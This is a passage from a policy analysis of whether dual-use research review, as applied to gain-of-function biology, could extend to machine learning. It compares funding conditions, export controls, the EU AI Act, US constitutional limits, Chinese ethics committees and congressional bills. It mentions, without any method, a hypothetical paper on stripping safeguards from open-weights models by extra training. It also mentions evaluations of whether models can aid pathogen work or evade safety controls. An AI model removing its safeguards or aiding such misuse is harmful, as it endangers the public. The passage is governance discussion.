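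Agencies have been much quicker to stop whole categories of work. NIH's 2025 suspension of DGOF projects covered even unfunded collaborations, and the agency did not have to accuse anyone of a violation. The suspension came amid wider cuts. NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Researchers have less reason to report problems if they think they may lose their funding anyway.

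### Privately funded research

The United States Government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all DGOF research by American organisations would need further legislation. A working group of officials is to consider how to manage the risks of privately funded work. 虎嗅网 reports that the government plans a new law for this, which Congress would have to pass.

The policy still affects some privately funded projects through the institutions that host them. A university with federal life-sciences funding must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research that other sponsors pay for, and report it to its main federal funder once a year. The funder treats the report as confidential business information where appropriate. The ban on funding does not cover these projects, so a foundation could legally pay for an experiment that NIH would have to refuse to fund.

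Baer considers this institution-wide reach one of the policy's most important features, but points out that nobody has explained what the reports should contain. It is also unclear how the rules apply to joint ventures, affiliated hospitals and research foundations that are legally separate from a university. A university might be able to avoid the duty by moving a sensitive project to one of them.

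Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar review. If they don't, they may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later. A start-up that hopes to sell vaccines to the government might take this seriously, but a company with no such plans can ignore it.

Computer scientists already work under at least one funding condition that covers a whole institution. An institution that gets more than $50 million a year in federal science support must certify to NIH that it runs a research security programme, according to *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies*, a notice from UMBC, a university in Maryland. The programme must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training. The government could add review of risky machine learning papers to such a certification, which would require most large research universities to set up a committee.

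The White House's 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly exempts computational work, but its science office will convene a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### Who produces machine learning research

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, reports who produced the 95 models that Epoch AI judged notable in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). Companies and universities together produced another five, and universities alone produced one.

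| | Companies | Universities | Others, including joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| AI papers worldwide, 2024 | 11% | 68% | 20% |
| AI papers from the United States, 2024 | About 25% | About 51% | About 25% |

Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so the list does not include every model. The shares for papers leave out authors whose employer is unknown. An author's employer may also differ from the funder, since a professor can have company funding and a company can hold a federal grant. But the contrast is too large for these problems to explain.

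The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many papers American grant conditions could reach. The United States accounts for 7.3% of AI papers, but the database gives no country for 39.3%. Among papers with a known country, the American share is about 12%, and universities write about half of those:

12% × 51% ≈ 6%

Even if every American university paper were federally funded, funding conditions would cover only about 6% of the world's AI papers. They would cover a larger share of the influential ones. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an author at an American institution, and universities produce more of the most-cited papers than any other sector. The number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, possibly because companies now publish less of their best work. Of 95 notable models, all but a few from companies, 80 were released without their training code.

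Private money is also plentiful. Citing the same survey, Quartz reported private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure excludes government funds, which have invested an estimated $184 billion in Chinese AI firms since 2000. The Chinese government may therefore have more financial influence over these firms than the American government has over OpenAI or Google.

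Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who want to classify language model research as dual-use research of concern (DURC), wrote in 2023 that the usual funding controls are "not in place for LLMs" because private companies pay for most of the work, and that a DURC framework would lack "teeth". The newer figures support them on models, but they were too pessimistic about papers, at least in the United States, where universities still write about half.

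### Other ways to require review

**Public computing programmes** are the closest substitute for grants as a way to enforce review. The US National Science Foundation leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers, data and models. The programme could make review a condition of access, which would cover researchers who have no federal grant. But companies that own data centres don't need the programme, and neither do researchers whose experiments are small enough to run on a rented chip.

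Government agencies can use procurement to influence how companies review machine learning work. An agency that buys a model can require the developer to show how it tested the model and who approved its release, and can refuse to renew the contract if the evidence is poor. This works best on companies that badly want government business. It gives the agency more influence over the product than over research papers, which most contracts would not mention.

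**Conference rules** apply to authors in any country and with any funder, and a conference can refuse a paper without going to court. Conferences matter a great deal to careers in machine learning, and Stanford HAI counted more than 26,000 people at NeurIPS in 2025. But conferences published only about 62,000 of the roughly 258,000 AI papers in 2024. A similar number were in preprint repositories with no conference or journal recorded, though some of these were probably published later.

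Export controls can restrict hardware, unpublished technology and some software. They are a poor way to control papers, because American export rules generally do not apply to information already published or arising in fundamental research intended for publication. The Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's H5N1 paper, but American officials would have to change their rules to do the same. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the export of weights for the closed models trained with the most compute. The rule left out open weights, and the department announced in May that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply.

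**Statutes** are the only option on this list that can bind a private company regardless of what it sells or where it publishes. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report to the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Bills in Congress would go further. No law now in force requires a company to submit an ordinary research paper for approval.

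### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but excludes testing in real-world conditions.

A university can therefore train a model for its own experiments without the Act applying, and so can a company until it releases the model. Releasing it for free can still end the exemption, because the Act counts free supply in the course of a commercial activity as putting a model on the market. The Act would probably cover a company that posts open weights to attract customers, but not a university that shares a model with other scientists.

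These exemptions protect academic freedom and spare small laboratories much paperwork. But they exclude from the Act most of what a review committee would want to see. A team can publish a method for removing safeguards without placing anything on the market, because a paper is not a model. The second exemption also excludes risky experiments inside a company, at a stage when people could still change the plan.

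### US limits on stopping publication

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to forbid publication in advance. Courts call this prior restraint and presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers continue printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them.

The best-known exception is a 1979 case in which a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The judge relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons information even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. Machine learning has no equivalent law. The government dropped the case a few months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere.

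Computer code has some of the same protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is less clear, because people don't read weights to learn a developer's ideas, and courts do not seem to have settled the question. A law restricting the release of dangerous weights would probably be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one restricting the accompanying paper.

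National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985, adds a second limit for government-funded research. It states that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. "Fundamental research" means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary or industrial work. If national security requires control, agencies should classify the work. Otherwise they may not restrict how researchers conduct or report fundamental research, except as statutes provide.

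Classification would not help much with private laboratories. Under the current executive order on secrecy, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A company's paper on its own model would usually not qualify.

The 2012 dual-use policy stayed within these limits. If a mitigation plan was not enough, the funder could ask the researchers to redact a paper voluntarily, or it could classify the work or withdraw the money. The 2026 policy refers to limits on information that an agency has "required as a condition of funding" but does not mention the 1985 directive. If an agency used such a condition to hold back an unclassified paper, the researchers could cite the directive, although a later president can change or revoke it.

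Courts have limited the conditions the government can attach to a grant or contract. In 1991 a federal court struck down a clause in an NIH contract that would have stopped Stanford researchers from discussing preliminary results of artificial heart research without official approval. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme.

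A condition on machine learning grants would be easier to defend if it required authors to have a paper reviewed but did not let officials forbid publication, and if it covered only the funded project. A duty to report other projects, like the one in the 2026 policy, is easier to defend than a duty to keep quiet about them.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the German and Austrian constitutions explicitly protect freedom of research, which they see as a permanent counterweight to dual-use rules.

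### One paper by three different authors

Suppose three researchers independently discover that a few hours of extra training removes the safeguards from a popular open-weights model. Each wants to post a paper and the code. The first leads a federally funded group at an American university, the second works in an American company's laboratory, and the third is an independent developer in Brazil who rents computers by the hour.

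| Lever | University group | Company laboratory | Developer in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant condition | Yes, if the funder writes one | Only if the company takes a grant | No |
| Public computing programme | Yes, if the project uses it | Rarely | No |
| US procurement | Rarely | Yes, if the company sells to the government | No |
| Conference rules | If the group submits the paper | If the company submits the paper | If the developer submits the paper |
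| US export controls | Not for published work | Not for published work | Not for published work |
| EU AI Act | Research exemption | Covers released models, not the paper | Probably not |

Funding conditions would reach the university group most easily. Its funder could require the PI to answer a short list of questions and wait for the committee's advice before posting anything. Noncompliance would put the PI's grant and the university's many other grants at risk. But the group could claim that a student did the work on their own time with a $50 account. The university might find this hard to disprove, so its rules would need to cover unfunded projects too.

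A company has more lawyers and money than a grant-funded university, and fewer obligations. Its customers, including government agencies, can ask for an internal review process, and a statute could require one. At present, it is mostly up to the company whether anyone outside the research team reads a paper before publication.

The developer in Brazil can post the paper the same afternoon. A preprint server may reject it and a code-hosting site may remove the files, but the developer can use another site. American funding rules could not apply, though Brazilian law could. Developers like this one are numerous enough to matter. Stanford HAI reports that users with no listed affiliation have taken a growing share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

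If all three find the method within a few weeks of each other, a funding condition that delays only the university group protects very little and puts the most open of the three at a disadvantage. The group's students might reasonably decide to work at the company, where they would have better computers and perhaps no review committee.

### Influence beyond the grant

Funding conditions may still be worth having, because people without grants sometimes adopt the same rules. A university may find it simpler to review all its projects the same way than to check who paid for each one. Universities also train many of the researchers whom companies later hire. The 2026 biology policy requires annual training on DGOF at every institution with federal life-sciences funding, and a similar course in machine learning would reach students before they had a commercial reason to ignore it.

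The record in biology is mixed. Researchers and editors rarely flag risky work, which gives some support to Grinbaum and Adomaitis's view that the dual-use rules had little lasting effect on science.

NIH's Guidelines for recombinant DNA did much better, and many companies follow them voluntarily. In 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made them compulsory for recombinant DNA work in the city, including work with no federal money. The council could adopt the containment levels and committee system that NIH had already written and local scientists were already using, instead of inventing its own.

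Companies had more reason to follow the Guidelines than they have to follow dual-use policies, because containment also protects their own workers and neighbours. They gain less from delaying a paper that might help a stranger commit a crime. But a conference, large customer or legislature that wanted to require dual-use review would find it much easier if several universities had already tried it under a grant and published their forms, decisions and mistakes.

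## Who has proposed extending dual-use review to AI, and what came of it?

Federal officials, scientific advisers, universities and members of Congress have all proposed some kind of dual-use review for AI. Some proposals would cover only models trained on biological data, others all computational biology, and a few AI research in general. Most have not been put into effect. In July 2026 the US government decided to limit its own biology rules mostly to laboratory work.

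### Biological models

The 2024 US policy included voluntary guidance on in silico (entirely computational) research, which recommended reviewing models that directly enable the design of certain pathogens or toxins. A university could ignore this advice without risking its grants. NIH dropped the policy in May 2025, before anyone could find out how many projects such a review would catch.

Two months earlier, the National Academies had published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had requested. It concluded that AI systems "still lack the requisite understanding" of complex biology to design self-replicating pathogens from scratch, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired the study, later explained at the National Academies workshop on computational biology that AI tools could not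 make a highly transmissible virus because the necessary data did not exist. They design molecules well, she said, because that task is fairly simple and there is plenty of data.

The study therefore recommended an "if-then" approach, in which officials decide in advance which developments would change the risk and how they will respond to each. For example, if someone collects a certain kind of dataset, agencies would start checking whether models have gained a certain ability. One workshop participant suggested that if a model can design a novel pathogen with high fidelity, experts should review the paper before publication.

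People who disagree about today's danger can still agree on an if-then rule, but someone has to notice when the condition is met and have the authority to carry out the response. In September 2025, researchers reported designing working bacteriophages with a genome model, and no federal agency seems to have decided in advance how to respond to such a result. More than a year later, Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, was still calling for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

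In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed that the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) periodically review the scientific literature for risks from biological AI tools. This would add no work for researchers and would not rely on them to flag their own papers. However, the review could find dangerous papers only after publication, so it would mainly help warn officials about future ones.

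#### The Belfer Center's recommendations

The most complete American plan is *Deterrence by Resilience*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 August 2026. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to give binding powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that currently tests models only if developers agree. CAISI would regulate models that exceed set thresholds of compute and capability, and could also regulate smaller models with worrying biological abilities or biological training data.

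Developers would have to test these models before release and again after major updates. The tests would ask whether a model can:

- write usable instructions for making or modifying a pathogen;
- help someone without laboratory experience get past the practical difficulties;
- improve a pathogen's delivery, virulence or ability to evade immunity;
- get around existing safety and security controls.

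Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that CAISI be able to fine companies that fail to comply, and that developers have to meet basic safety requirements to receive federal grants, contracts or cloud credits. They also recommend that developers of the most advanced biological design tools write a dual-use risk assessment before releasing open weights. This part of their plan is closest to the old DURC review, though it applies to a model and not to the paper about it.

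They also want the government to host biological models for developers who cannot afford to run a secure service. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, only through a website. Researchers objected because they could not run or adapt the model themselves, and the company then released the code and gave the weights to academic users who applied. A public host that let approved researchers adapt models securely might have met some of these objections.

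None of this is in force. The Belfer plan still describes the new biology policy as unpublished, so it is not a response to the government's July decision on computational research. Congress had done little about AI and biology by then, judging by the plan's list of related bills. The AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, from the previous Congress, would only have required a study, and no committee took it up for amendment. A 2025 Senate bill for a national strategy on AI threats to public health had got no further.

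### All computational biology

Some computational research could raise concerns even if it doesn't involve designing an organism. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos told the 2025 workshop about EpiCast, which simulates how a respiratory disease spreads among people. Officials used such simulations during the COVID-19 pandemic to decide how to respond. But a simulation that shows where an intervention would fail might also help an attacker, and a review limited to biological design tools would miss it.

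Workshop participants therefore discussed review for the whole of computational biology. According to the National Academies record, their ideas included a tiered system of checks, starting with the riskiest work, and a "Capability of Concern" list similar to the DURC categories. Some suggested that researchers register every project, even the lowest-risk ones, with a risk assessment before starting. Either an existing institutional committee or a new outside body with a broader reach might oversee the register. An interagency group could advise on difficult cases.

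Registration is the most ambitious of these ideas and probably the hardest to carry out. It would reveal projects that have no grant proposal, but participants did not know how it could work for people outside institutions. They also left open whether the field should have a governing body. The workshop produced a record of individual opinions rather than agreed recommendations, so agencies had nothing specific to accept or reject.

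Journal editors have had no system for handling difficult cases, so they have decided them one by one. Kenneth Oye of MIT told the workshop about a manuscript on gene drives, genetic changes that can spread through a wild population. The editor at *Science* had no specific policy for it. She consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and limited what the journal published. An editor at *Nature* decided not to restrict a paper on making opiates in yeast. Oye thought this method worked reasonably well if editors and authors were trustworthy, but it also depends on an editor noticing the problem.

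#### Livermore's reviews

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is the clearest American example of dual-use review applied in practice to computation. Livermore's Jim Brase told the workshop that the laboratory was extending its existing reviews for dual-use research of concern (DURC) and enhanced pandemic pathogens to computational research. One of its projects uses computers to design antibodies to protect soldiers.

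Livermore has advantages over a typical machine learning department. It already has security staff and biologists, its researchers are employees, and most of its projects combine computation with experiments. A reviewer who is examining the experiments can look at the model too.

Even so, Brase said that the laboratory lacked the tools and policies to decide on releases in "systematic and consistent and defend-able ways". Its rules were clear on doing research safely but less clear on sharing the results. Its staff made decisions about releasing data and models every day, and companies, universities and other agencies often had a say. Brase did not report how many projects the reviewers had examined or changed, so outsiders cannot tell how well the practice works. If a laboratory with this much expertise finds release decisions hard, a university that simply adds computation to its IRE's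 duties will probably struggle more.

### What the July 2026 policy decided

The United States Government's 2026 policy applies in full when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a biological agent based on a computer design and the work would be DGOF or potential DGOF. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even when researchers develop new models or design novel forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved.

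In the policy, "entity of concern" covers research in a country of concern, and research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The exception therefore depends on who does the computing and where, not on how dangerous the design is. Officials were due to list the entities of concern by 17 November 2026.

Suppose a team in Ohio has a federal grant and wants to design flu viruses that spread more easily.

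| What happens | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| The team designs the viruses on its own computers | Does not prohibit it |
| The team asks NIH for money to make one | Bars funding if the work is DGOF; requires ITPRB review if it is potential DGOF |
| A partner in a country of concern does some of the computing under the grant | Bars funding |
| The team posts the designs, and a foreign laboratory makes one with its own money | Does not reach the foreign laboratory |

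The Ohio team may still have some paperwork, because institutions must check all their life-sciences research against the policy's definitions. "Life sciences research" includes bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data. But dangerous gain-of-function research is research "with a biological agent", so a principal investigator who works only with digital sequences could normally attest that the project does not qualify. The policy does not specify how to treat a project that combines risky designs with harmless laboratory work. Such projects may be common at places like Livermore.

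The policy sets no deadline for the interagency group that will monitor AI and biology, and it neither lets the group stop projects nor requires it to publish anything. The ITPRB has more authority, but the fields its members must cover do not include computer science, although it can add others. It may therefore have trouble assessing a virus designed by a model, even when the laboratory work brings the project within its remit.

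The administration knew of the risk when it made this decision. As Nextgov pointed out, the administration had warned in its 2025 AI Action Plan that AI could help people make harmful pathogens. But it also wants AI to speed up science through its Genesis Mission, which has biotechnology among its priorities, and monitoring lets it acknowledge the danger without slowing that work.

### Why stop at the laboratory?

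Stuart called designs that exist only on a computer hypotheses, and said that people would need to worry about them as biological agents only once someone made them. A team may generate thousands of designs, most of which will fail. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that it is nearly impossible to predict how a design will perform in the lab, so a reviewer who saw only the computer files would often be guessing.

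A laboratory also has a building, equipment and a biosafety committee that reviewers can inspect, while a researcher can copy a model to another country in minutes. Earlier review could slow useful work too. Gronvall blamed some of the gaps in scientists' knowledge of H5N1 on how hard it had become to study the virus.

These are good reasons not to ban computational research but weaker ones for skipping review before publication, because someone other than the designer could make the virus. If the Ohio team publishes its designs and never does the experiment, its work may never reach the policy's next checkpoint.

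The laboratory barrier may also be getting lower. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center told the workshop that language models were becoming valuable for experiments as well as computer work, and that a design tool could be useful without being fully accurate. Stuart agreed, though she thought anyone without a laboratory still posed a much smaller threat. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues are more worried about cloud laboratories, where machines carry out experiments that customers submit online. These businesses have to follow federal biosafety levels only if they take federal money, and no common rule requires them to check who their customers are.

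Turning a design into an organism usually requires an order for synthetic DNA, which is a natural place for another check, but screening these orders has gaps. In 2017, Canadian researchers reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from fragments bought from a company that screened its orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the government's screening system applies to federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend it to other customers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory.

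Drawing the line at the laboratory is therefore reasonable as a limit on the funding ban, provided someone screens DNA orders properly, but risky as the only checkpoint. It would also be of little use for most machine learning research. A model that finds software flaws or writes fraudulent messages can do harm without a laboratory, so reviewers would have no later physical step at which to intervene.

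### AI research in general

Few people have proposed applying dual-use review to AI research as a whole. Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted to classify work on powerful generative models as dual-use research of concern (DURC), but they named no reviewer with the power to delay a paper. No government seems to have adopted the idea.

Stanford University has tried something narrower in one of its AI grant programmes, as Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and society review*. Applicants wrote a statement about how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of professors from different fields then discussed the statement with them, and applicants could not receive their money until they had completed the process.

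Dual use and harm to minority groups were among the problems the panel raised most often. In a small survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging evidence that AI researchers will accept review at the proposal stage. It does not show that the panel prevented any misuse, and the review was required only for researchers seeking Stanford funding.

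#### China's ethics committees

China goes further, because its rules for science and technology ethics review explicitly cover AI and apply to companies as well as universities. The science ministry and nine other government bodies issued them on a trial basis in 2023, and they took effect that December. An institution that works on AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive areas. Researchers need the committee's approval before they start. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the institution, and usually has 30 days to decide.

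For some projects, a group of outside experts must then check the committee's decision. The government's list of these projects has seven entries, three of which concern AI or related systems:

- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks;
- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health.

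This is close to the capability categories that American researchers have proposed for biological models. It also applies to privately funded companies, which grant conditions don't reach. In August 2025, China's industry ministry published draft rules that would adapt the procedure to AI.

But the Chinese committees consider whether an algorithm is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, which may not reveal how someone else could misuse it, so the system is not really dual-use review. The entry on public opinion also reflects the government's interest in controlling political speech, so a democracy would have good reason not to copy it. There seem to be no public figures on how often the committees have rejected or changed an AI project.

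### The bills in Congress

The three main AI bills before the US Congress would review models rather than research papers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest release rule, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the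 least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three proposals would cover private companies that are not bound by grant conditions. But a university team could still publish a cheap way to remove the safeguards from an open-weights model, because the team would not be releasing an advanced model of its own. Evaluators inside a company might see risky research before publication, though reviewing papers would not be their main job.

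The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Which proposals people have tried

| Proposal | What triggers review | Who reviews | Power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US policy | Models that directly enable design of certain pathogens or toxins | The institution | None; voluntary | Dropped in May 2025 |
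| *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* | New data or abilities agreed in advance | Federal agencies | None specified for papers | On paper |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Regular search of the literature | UK AI Security Institute | None over publication | On paper |
| Belfer Center | Compute, biological ability or biological training data | CAISI | Fines and loss of federal money | On paper |
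| 2025 workshop | Registration or a list of capabilities | Undecided | Undecided | On paper |
| Livermore | The laboratory's own computational biology | Its existing reviewers | An employer's control over staff | Tried; results not public |
| 2026 US policy | Laboratory work based on a design, or an entity of concern | PI, IRE, funder and ITPRB | Refusal or loss of funding | Issued; no clear sign that review has begun |
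| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Work on powerful generative models | Undecided | None; mainly symbolic | On paper |
| Stanford | An application to a participating grant programme | A panel of professors | Withholding the grant | Tried |
| China | Ethically sensitive research, including AI | Ethics committee, then outside experts for listed projects | Refusal of approval | In force since December 2023 |
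| Bills in Congress | Advanced models | A new Commerce Department regulator | Blocking a model | Not law |

Livermore, Stanford and China could start their reviews without first persuading researchers to volunteer, because Livermore employs its researchers, Stanford controlled the grants, and the Chinese government can give orders to companies. Most of the American proposals that have not been carried out need Congress to create a new power or an agency to accept a new duty.

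Livermore's experience would be the most useful to other institutions, because its reviewers have applied DURC rules to real models. The laboratory could publish anonymous summaries of a few cases, including what changes the reviewers requested and whether they allowed the model's release. Other institutions would then have the worked examples that the 2026 policy lacks.
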